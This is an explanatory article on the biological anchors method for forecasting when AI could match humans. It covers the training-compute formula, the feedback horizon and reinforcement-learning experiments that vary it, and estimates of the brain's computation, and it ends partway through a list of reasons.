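# Feedback horizons and biological anchors: estimating when AI could match humans on all tasks

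## What the method estimates and the quantities it uses

The biological anchors method is a way of forecasting advanced AI by estimating how much computation it would take to train a model that can do whatever people can do, and in what year someone could afford that much. Nobody can measure the amount of computation needed before such a model exists, so the method starts from a biological anchor, which is a quantity taken from biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs each second. The most developed version is Ajeya Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

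In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, describes the method in terms of money. It uses the usual patterns in training costs to estimate the price of training a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, then estimates the year when somebody would pay that price. In 2021, Karnofsky put the price at about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how quickly the price falls and budgets grow.

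AI also needs data, ideas and people, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gave several reasons for focusing on computation in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report. Computation is easy to count. Many techniques that now work well are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. The computation used in training had also grown about ten billion times since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown 44 times since 2012, although the second figure comes from image recognition alone and is a weak guide to progress elsewhere. Cotra accepts that having enough computation may not be sufficient, because a developer might be able to pay for the training run and still lack suitable data or a suitable environment to train the model in.

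### Three milestones

People who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive are often dating different events.

AI that matches humans on every task is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but definitions differ on how much "every" covers. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra compared OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", with Wikipedia's, systems that match or surpass humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Any definition limited to cognitive tasks leaves out manual work. The wording also has a large effect on forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition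 and 2116 under another.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In an interview on Filan's podcast about AI risk, Cotra said it would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She likes this definition because it avoids arguments about whether the AI is one program or many, or whether it has feelings. But it doesn't specify a system whose cost a forecaster could estimate. Cotra therefore uses a stand-in, the "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about this change if people ran many copies of it.

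Some forecasts target a narrower milestone, the automation of a single field. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", which it described in 2025 as an AI able to replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a different test, whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This test seems easier to pass, since AI could be worth more to a company than its engineers even if the company would do worse without them. Cotra drew the same distinction in Planned Obsolescence in 2026. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce any output at all, "parity" when removing the AI would hurt more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. She thinks a change of definition can easily double or triple the median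 forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

Cotra's 2020 report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, using as a proxy the year when training a transformative model becomes affordable. This date is closely related to the date when AI matches humans on all tasks, but not identical to it. Cotra pictured a virtual worker who could do a remote employee's work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought such a worker would be sufficient for a transformation but not necessary. A transformative model could be superhuman at some tasks, lack some human abilities, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall. Matching humans on every task should therefore take at least as much computation as she estimated, and probably somewhat more.

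Automating one field could come well before either of the broader milestones. Automating AI research could also bring those milestones forward. The 2020 estimate has no term for this effect, but later models by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI, which start from the same training requirement, include one.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameter count, P, is how many it has. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output. A language model usually reads or writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, in each forward pass.

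A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. In a simple network, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so a model with a billion parameters performs about two billion FLOP per pass. Training compute is always a total number of FLOP, which measures an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of speed.

Training sets the parameters, which start at random values, and the standard procedure is gradient descent. Suppose the task is to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The model labels a photograph, and the training program compares the label with the right answer and computes an error score. The program then works backwards through the network to calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error. It adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that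 reduces the error, then repeats the process with new photographs, perhaps millions of times.

Reinforcement learning is for tasks with no right answer to copy. The model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. It generally also uses gradient descent, with the score replacing the known answer. Cotra's example of an AI that handles customer service calls is trained both ways. The model first learns to predict text from the internet, then to predict what human representatives said in recorded calls. Reinforcement learning then improves it using ratings of its own calls. The training program can mark a predicted word immediately, but a rating might not come until the call ends.

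The last term is the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read about three or four words of ordinary prose per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words in one second of clock time goes through 1,000 subjective seconds. If its hardware performs 1,000 times as many FLOP per second as a human brain, it uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain does. Researchers can use this unit to compare models and people by how much data they have processed, however fast the hardware runs. A billion words, for instance, is about nine years of non-stop reading at human speed.

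### The formula

Cotra writes the computation needed for training as a product:

**Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second when it runs.
- H is the feedback horizon, the average amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model improved it. Cotra calls it the "effective horizon length".
- P is the parameter count.
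- α is the scaling exponent, which fixes how quickly the need for data grows as the model gets bigger.
- K is a constant that turns P^α into an actual number of data points.

The last three combine into one quantity. K × P^α is the number of feedback episodes that training needs, where an episode is one horizon's worth of experience and counts as a single data point. The units then cancel as they should:

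(FLOP / subjective second) × (subjective seconds / episode) × (episodes) = FLOP

In an invented example, a model performs 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, has a horizon of 10 subjective seconds and needs a billion episodes. Its training takes 10 × 10^9 = 10^10 subjective seconds of experience, and 10^12 × 10^10 = 10^22 FLOP. At human pace that experience would last more than 300 years, so developers have to run models much faster than human thought. Cotra expects that training with the longest horizons would require thousands of forward passes per second to finish in a reasonable time.

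Because the formula is a product, an error in F, H or K changes the total by the same factor. If the true horizon is ten times longer than the assumed one, training takes ten times as much compute. Model size has a stronger effect because it enters twice. A larger model takes more compute to run, which raises F, and it also needs more episodes. If F grows in proportion to P, the total grows as P^(1+α). A model ten times larger then takes 100 times as much compute to train if α is 1, and about 32 times as much if α is 0.5.

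Some of the inputs are better supported than others. F comes from estimates of the brain's computation, adjusted for how well engineers' designs compare with nature's. P comes from F, using the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. K and α come from theory and experiments on much smaller models. H has no comparable measurement. Cotra calls it "my biggest source of uncertainty" and finds any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

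Four of the six hypotheses about training compute in her report use the formula. The other two take a total directly from biology. One uses the computation a brain performs while a child grows to adulthood, and the other uses the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution.

### Where the estimate came from

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI and wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. The project grew out of discussions with the technical advisers Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, though she took sole responsibility for the conclusions. The draft is dated July 2020, and she released it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). In the post she cautioned that many of the numbers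 were still changing and that the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She built on earlier forecasts based on the brain's computation, which the roboticist Hans Moravec began in the 1970s and Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg continued around 2000.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his estimates of the brain's computing power changed. He first counted switching operations in the brain and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he compared the retina with computer vision programs that did a similar job, scaled up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina does the work of a computer running a billion instructions per second and the brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives 10^14. He then extended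 the historical fall in computing costs to estimate when a cheap machine would be that powerful. The mid-1980s version pointed to a $10,000 computer in about 2020 or 2030, and the 1990s version to a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The AI Futures Project dates his forecasts differently, at 2010 and then 2040.

Moravec's calculation gives the price of a computer that could run a program like the brain, but leaves out the work of finding that program. In his 1974 plan for a giant machine, he assumed that the growing computer would serve as "a platform to evolve the algorithms", and he put no separate figure on that work. His adviser John McCarthy took nearly the opposite view, that existing computers were already fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Cotra's contribution was to count the computation needed to search for the program. In the formula, Moravec estimated something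 like F, and Cotra multiplied it by H × K × P^α, the amount of experience the model needs to perform well. She told Filan that others might have done this briefly before, but that hers was the first thorough public treatment.

Including training moves the forecast later, and Cotra's median came out at about 2050, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the error at around twenty years, while the AI Futures Project thinks the older and cruder forecasts have held up surprisingly well. This is a weak argument for leaving training out, because Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to a different input, how fast algorithms improve, which Cotra had said she researched least.

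The estimate proceeds in this order:

1. Define the feedback horizon and work out why a longer one makes training more expensive.
2. Set the size of the model, F and P, from the brain.
3. Estimate how many feedback episodes a model of that size needs.
4. Choose a horizon for work that takes people months or years.
5. Multiply the terms to get total training compute, and weight the competing hypotheses.
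6. Find the year in which someone could afford that total.
7. Check the horizon assumption against the models of 2025 and 2026.

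## What a feedback horizon is and why a longer one costs more training

The feedback horizon is how much experience, measured as an amount of data, it takes to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change improved a model. This follows Cotra's definition, which the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes.

If two copies of a model that differ slightly in one parameter both predict the next word of a text, each gets a score after every word, and a difference between them soon shows up. If each copy runs a company instead, a year might pass before the accounts show which is doing better. Gradient descent bases each adjustment on an estimate of which changes would help, though it doesn't literally run two copies. The feedback horizon measures how much experience it takes to get a usable estimate.

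The definition doesn't specify how small the change is or how confident one has to be about its effect, and both affect the horizon. Even in next-word prediction, a single word is weak evidence about the effect of a tiny change. The horizon is therefore more useful as a ratio between tasks than as an exact number of seconds. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, gives next-word prediction a horizon of 1, which makes it a natural unit for measuring the horizons of other tasks.

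The feedback horizon describes training, so it differs from the "time horizon" that METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports for finished models. A model's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate.

### What makes a horizon long

The most obvious cause of a long feedback horizon is delay. Someone balancing a pole on their hand learns within a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision did. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* puts the difference at up to eight orders of magnitude. A year is about 30 million seconds, roughly 100 million times as long as the third of a second that feedback from the pole might take.

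Cotra lists several other causes. Rewards can be sparse, meaning few actions produce any score. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses gets one score per game, however many moves it made. Sparse rewards are often also late, but the two problems can occur separately. For example, a shop gets sales figures every day, but they may reflect decisions from a year ago.

Noise lengthens the horizon even when feedback is quick. Suppose a model that makes sales calls succeeds on half of them, and a change would raise this to 51%. Each version would need about 20,000 calls for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If the change raised the rate to 60%, each would need about 200. More data doesn't remove bias in the score, however. If customers' ratings depend more on politeness than on correct answers, training on those ratings will mostly make the model more polite.

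Some inputs are also rare but very important. If a change to an autopilot matters only when an engine fails, and an engine fails on one flight in 100,000, only about ten flights in a million are informative.

Most jobs involve skills with different horizons, and H is an average of those horizons. Cotra illustrates this with a simulated body that has many joints to control and earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to move at all is complicated but has a short horizon. Learning which direction to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but "keep going left" is so simple that the model needs few examples to learn it. If 9,990 of every 10,000 data points concern movement, with a horizon of 1, and the other 10 concern direction, the average horizon is (9,990 × 1 + 10 × 10,000) / 10,000, or about 11 steps.

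Something similar may have happened with the program OpenAI trained to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight for control of a map. A game takes about 20 minutes, but the program played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat skills made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra is unsure how well the averaging describes real systems, since it is very hard to tell what share of a model's capacity goes to each skill.

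### The units, and whether tasks or models have horizons

Early readers of the draft complained that the units were unclear. The horizon is an amount of data in the definition, subjective seconds in the discussion, and subjective seconds per sample in the formula.

A horizon's length can be given in subjective seconds or in subjective seconds per sample, because one sample is one horizon's worth of experience. Similarly, a lesson lasts 50 minutes, and 30 lessons at 50 minutes per lesson take 1,500 minutes. Converting data into subjective seconds requires an assumption about how much data a person processes per second. For text, we can use reading speed, which gives about 0.3 subjective seconds per word. Data from a robot's cameras and joint sensors has no equally natural rate.

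F × H is the computation in one feedback episode, and it doesn't depend on how much data a subjective second contains, as long as F and H use the same rate. If a forecaster doubles the data in a subjective second, the model performs twice as many FLOP per subjective second, but the horizon lasts half as many subjective seconds. Forecasters using this method risk mixing rates, because F comes from the brain's computation per second, while a guess at H may come from how long people take to do a job.

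Readers also disagreed about whether a horizon belongs to a task or to a model. Some thought only tasks have horizons. On this view, it makes no sense to ask for "the horizon of GPT-3", because that language model, released by OpenAI in 2020, could do many tasks. Others took the definition to describe a training run, which has an average number of subjective seconds per sample. The draft mostly assumes developers train a model directly on one transformative task, in which case both readings give the same number.

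The average horizon over training and the horizon of the job itself are very different when developers train a model mostly on text and only briefly on the job. Suppose a model first predicts a trillion words, with a horizon of 0.3 seconds each, and then practises a job 10,000 times, with a horizon of a million seconds, or about 12 days. The text provides 3 × 10^11 seconds of experience, and the job adds 10^10, or about 3% more. Dividing the total by the number of word predictions and practice attempts gives an average horizon of about 0.31 seconds, although the job's horizon is 12 days.

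The formula needs the average horizon over the whole training run, because the compute required depends on the total amount of experience. H therefore depends on how developers train the model as well as on the job. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* makes this point about transfer from other tasks and about curricula, in which a model practises easier versions of a task first. With either method, putting the job's own horizon into the formula overestimates the compute. The post suggests estimating each phase of training separately, which its author had not yet tested, and tentatively concludes that horizons are too hard to measure for the formula to give reliable figures. People who learn to run a company probably get much of their feedback in far less than months or years, but nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter tasks or how much weight to give each one.

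### How delay makes learning noisier

When rewards arrive late, the training program has to work out which earlier actions produced them, a problem called credit assignment. A simple method credits every action with all the rewards that follow it, up to some limit. This works on average because good actions tend to precede higher rewards, but in any single case most of the rewards credited to an action had other causes.

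Suppose a model makes a long series of unrelated decisions, and each earns one point about half the time. If the program scores each decision by its own point, the score has a variance of 0.25. If it scores each decision by the total of 100 points, starting with its own, the other 99 points are unrelated to that decision but raise the variance to 25. A better decision raises the score by the same amount as before, but the score's random variation, measured by the standard deviation, is ten times larger.

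This noise carries over to the gradient, because the program calculates the gradient from the scores. Averaging over more samples before each adjustment reduces the noise. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so with the longer horizon in this example, the program needs 100 times as many samples, and about 100 times as much computation, to get an equally reliable gradient.

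### An experiment that varied the horizon

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this reasoning and, more generally, measured how reinforcement learning scales. A language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but game scores rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a model needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The researchers therefore rated each model by the smallest amount of compute that could train a model of any size in the same family to the same score.

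On this scale, performance followed a power law in both model size and the number of interactions, where an interaction is one action and its result. The best model size for a given budget also followed a power law:

**best model size = coefficient × compute^exponent**

The exponent determines how quickly the best model size grows with the budget. The coefficient scales the whole relationship, so a model of a given size might need ten times more training in one environment than in another. If the horizon works as the biological anchors formula assumes, it should change the coefficient but not the exponent.

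Hilton and colleagues trained models on three video games from the Procgen collection, at two difficulty levels, for 200 million interactions each. They also trained models on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 for between 13.6 and 82.6 billion interactions. To study the horizon's effect in isolation, they built a third environment from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the model names a random digit it is shown and immediately earns one point if it is correct. Its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next, so the ideal training program would credit each answer only with its own point.

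The researchers then made credit assignment harder. Their program also credited each answer with later points, at a discount. A point one step later counted γ times as much as an immediate one, a point two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon in steps, and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and later points don't count. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and points from hundreds of steps later still have some effect.

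The amount of noise follows from the discount. The later points are independent, so their variances add up to (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) times the variance of one point. This sum is γ²/(1 − γ²), which equals (h + 1/h − 2)/4. The covariance matrix of the gradient, which records how much the estimates for all the parameters vary from sample to sample, is then approximately

**Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)**

Here Σ is the noise from the task itself, and Π, which absorbs the factor of a quarter, is the noise from crediting answers with points they didn't earn. Neither depends on h. The bracketed expression is 0 when h is 1, about 14 when h is 16, and about 254 when h is 256, so for long horizons it is close to h. Since a larger batch of samples can exactly offset a larger variance, the number of samples needed should be a constant plus a term proportional to h.

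Hilton and colleagues found roughly this when they counted the interactions each model needed to reach 99% accuracy. The fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the number of interactions even fell as h rose, which they attribute to poorly tuned training settings.

A forecast that simply multiplies by H could overstate how much more training a longer horizon needs, because part of the requirement is fixed. If a task needed a fixed million samples plus 10,000 for each step of horizon, raising the horizon from 1 to 100 steps would only double the total, from about one million to two million. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 steps would increase the total about 50 times, to 101 million. Training becomes proportional to the horizon only when the fixed part is negligible, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether this ever happens with realistic tasks.

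A longer horizon mostly changed the scaling law's coefficient. The measured exponent for MNIST fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but the lower figures are probably underestimates, because at long horizons the larger models hadn't trained for long enough to show which size was best for a given budget.

Across all the environments, the exponent ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8. Procgen gave 0.40 to 0.65 and Dota 2 about 0.76, compared with about 0.5 in the most careful measurements for language models. The formula's α describes the same relationship, expressed as the growth of experience with model size. An exponent of 0.5 corresponds to an α of 1, while 0.4 corresponds to 1.5 and 0.8 to 0.25. These differences would be enormous if extrapolated to a brain-sized model, but Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact values. They think careful measurement might give about 0.5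 everywhere.

The coefficients varied by much more than measurement error could plausibly explain. Dota 2 and MNIST with h = 1 had similar exponents, but a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2. Earlier research on generative models found a much smaller gap between small images and language, with images needing about 20 times as much training. The horizon is a plausible reason for the gap between Dota 2 and MNIST, although the two tasks differ in many other ways and nobody measured Dota 2's horizon separately. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the relevant horizon is the delay between rewards and the actions a model is learning at the time. In that case the horizon could grow during training, as the model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to ones with slower feedback.

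The MNIST experiment supports the mechanism, but it covers only part of what Cotra includes in the horizon. In the experiment, every answer earns a score, so rewards are never sparse, and the digits are independent, so the model never has to explore to find out where an action leads. In a long real task, a model might never succeed by chance, and then it would get no reward to learn from. Such tasks could therefore need more training than the experiment suggests, although the fixed part of the training requirement makes the total less than multiplying by H would give.

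### A theorem that seems to disagree

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that the number of episodes required to learn a tabular problem need only grow logarithmically with the length of an episode, provided that the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1. This seems to make the horizon almost irrelevant for tabular problems, which have few enough possible states and actions to list. Two years earlier, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal had conjectured that the number of episodes must grow at least polynomially with episode length, probably in proportion to it.

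Their method draws up a finite list of strategies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one, then uses recorded experience to test many of them at once. When the program tries one strategy, it stores what happened after each action in each state. It can combine these records to simulate a different strategy without running a new episode. The list grows quickly as episodes get longer, but the number of episodes needed depends only on the logarithm of the list's size.

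However, the theorem bounds only the number of episodes, and each episode also gets longer. If the length rises from 100 steps to 10,000, the upper bound on the number of episodes rises at most eightfold, but each episode has 100 times as many steps. Total experience therefore grows at least in proportion to the length. This is close to what the biological anchors formula assumes, since its number of episodes doesn't depend on H. The MNIST experiment is consistent with this for long horizons. If the number of samples is a fixed part plus a part proportional to h, the number of episodes, which is samples divided by h, levels off as h grows.

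The theorem also applies to a setting very different from neural network training. Its bound grows as the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, those factors alone multiply to 10^19, and a model that reads text faces vastly more than 1,000 states. The theorem shows that a long horizon doesn't necessarily require many more episodes, but training a large network by gradient descent may still require them.

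### Shortening the horizon in practice

More recently, researchers have looked for ways to reduce the horizon. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded behaviour without acting. They chose four difficult tasks for simulated robots: rearranging eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount.

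None of the four standard methods tested could solve all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. Their success rates often stopped improving well below 100% as the data grew from a million steps to a billion. Making the network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but was far from enough.

Park and colleagues blame the horizon, but the mechanism they describe differs from the noise in the MNIST experiment. Many of these methods estimate the value of a situation from their own estimate for the next step, which in turn depends on their estimate for the step after that, so errors accumulate from step to step. More samples average out noise, but they don't necessarily remove these errors, which are biased in a consistent direction.

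To test this, they built a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, the learning program must choose the correct one of two actions, and a mistake sends it back to the start. One version of the program updated its estimates one step at a time, while another looked 64 steps ahead, so its chain of estimates had 1/64 as many links. The one-step version got worse faster as the lock got longer. Both versions predicted their own next estimates about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

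Shortening the chain also helped on the robot tasks, as did splitting a task into subgoals, with one part of the system choosing the next subgoal and another working out how to reach it. The researchers' method, SHARSA, does both. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, although it did not master them all. The researchers had simplified the tasks, for instance by giving the model exact positions instead of camera images, so the results show the horizon's effect when perception is easy.

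These results complicate the formula in two ways. With a poorly suited method, a long horizon can stop progress altogether instead of proportionally increasing the training required. Researchers can also shorten the effective horizon without changing the task, so H can fall as algorithms improve.

*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that act over many turns, for example by calling other programs and reading the results. It uses "horizon" to mean the maximum number of turns in an attempt. The developer chooses this limit, so it isn't the feedback horizon, but the two are related because the model gets feedback only at the end of an attempt, as a single score for success or failure.

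They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, such as email and shopping, and BFCL tests whether a model can call the right functions over several turns. On AppWorld, raising the limit on each attempt from 10 turns to 30 increased the smaller model's success rate from about 17% to 60%, counting the best of eight attempts. Limits between 30 and 60 turns gave about the same result, although each training step took more computation as the attempts got longer. On BFCL, results were similar for limits between 20 and 50 turns.

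Zhang and colleagues then had the training program adjust the limit automatically. The program takes the length that 90% of recent successful attempts stayed within, adds ten turns, and gradually moves the limit towards that total. They compared this method with fixed limits and with two earlier schedules that only raise the limit. The table gives the average success rate over eight attempts, in percent.

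| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Raised in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| Raised steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Set from successful attempts | 39.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

The automatic limit gave the best result in every column. In the middle of training on AppWorld, the larger model also used up to 25% fewer tokens per step with the automatic limit than with a fixed one. On BFCL, a limit of 50 turns gave both models worse results than a limit of 15 and made the smaller model's training unstable.

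The savings come from cutting off attempts that had become longer than the task required. The experiments vary how long a model may spend on the same tasks, and even the longest attempts last only tens of turns. They don't compare tasks whose results take different lengths of time to appear, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how many more attempts a model would need to learn a job if feedback came after a month instead of an hour.

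## Estimating the model's size from the brain

The first two inputs are F, the model's computation per subjective second, and P, its parameter count. Cotra took F from an estimate of the brain's computation, then derived P from F.

### How much computation would match a brain

The brain estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this.

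The computing power that is enough to match the brain may be far more than the minimum needed. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is steel. You could calculate that 100,000 bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but you still wouldn't know how few bricks a more efficient design could use.

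Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation required to imitate the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what they do. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses connect them. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels through its synapses to other neurons. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, which is slower than many earlier estimates assumed. This gives

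**(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second**

A simple model of one spike's effect on the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP per second. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for modeling whether each neuron fires. For 10^11 neurons, this is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, so the overall range stays about the same.

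The estimate also has to include learning, which Carlsmith is much less sure about. He thinks learning probably fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add little.

The true figure could still lie outside the range. One very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP per second for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and may duplicate each other's work, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

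The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's middle estimate then relies on assumptions he calls "very made-up". He assumes that matching people's accuracy would take 100 times more, or 10^12 FLOP per second, and that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole brain.

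He also revisits Moravec's calculation from the retina. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it does more, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's signals use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed, although they may use far more than necessary.

The limit method estimates a ceiling on the computation needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. This ceiling isn't strict, because the brain may not perform operations like FLOP at all. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and Carlsmith didn't check its results.

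| Method | Starting point | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Neurons, synapses and spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional | Retina, using Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Retina, using neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Limit | Energy the brain uses | about 7 × 10^21 at most |
| Communication | Comparison with one graphics chip | 10^14 or less |
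| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He isn't a neuroscientist, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also warns that the experts who spoke to him may have leaned towards low figures.

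By 2020, hardware had already passed Carlsmith's central figure for speed. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. But simulating a brain also takes memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

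### The extra factor of ten

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplied it by ten because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain, so F is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She treats this value of F as the centre of a wide distribution.

The estimate rests partly on comparisons between natural and engineered versions of the same thing. A dialysis machine uses about 1,000 times as much energy as a kidney for the same work, and artificial hearts perform 10 to 100 times worse than real ones. Solar panels capture sunlight about ten times more efficiently than leaves, but take about 10,000 times longer to recover what went into making them, so the result depends on the measure used. It also depends on which objects are compared, since an aeroplane carries far more than any bird and a pocket calculator multiplies much faster than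 a person.

Cotra also compared AI programs with animals whose brains perform a similar amount of computation. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she matched DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft with a honeybee and found them about equally impressive. The reviewer couldn't tell what this meant, since playing StarCraft and finding flowers are different tasks.

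*Open Thread 422* (2026) reports that David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the same blog, later noticed a problem with the comparisons between nature and engineering. Cotra had put the gap between models and the brain at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 300, give or take one order, before settling on the smaller adjustment. But kidneys, leaves and the energy efficiency of a graphics chip have little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020, so the same comparisons would have given nearly the same gap 20 years earlier or later. The blog's author found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

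The forecast assumes that better algorithms halve the training requirement every two to three years from 2020 onwards. A forecaster who had used these comparisons in 2000, with the other inputs unchanged, would have got the same requirement as in 2020. Twenty years of progress at the assumed rate should then have reduced it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but starting from the original figure in 2020 leaves out that reduction.

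The comparison with animals is less open to this objection because it used AI programs of the time, but it is vaguer. The factor of ten is a reasonable general allowance for imperfect engineering, but poor evidence about how good algorithms were in a particular year.

### From computation to parameters

To get from F to P, Cotra estimated how much computation a network performs with each parameter. A simple network performs about 2 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Networks that process images perform more because they reuse each parameter on many parts of an image. The ratio stays roughly constant as a given type of network grows, and Cotra put it between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per pass for typical types.

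The next step is to choose how many passes the model makes per second when it works at human speed. Developers can run the same network faster or slower, so the network itself doesn't settle this. Cotra chose 0.1 to 10 passes per second, for three reasons:

- **Synapses.** A spike passes through each synapse about 0.1 to 2 times per second. If parameters play roughly the role of synapses, the model should use each one about that often.
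- **Language.** People speak about 2.5 words per second in conversation, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1. A model that handles one token per pass needs a few passes per second to keep up.
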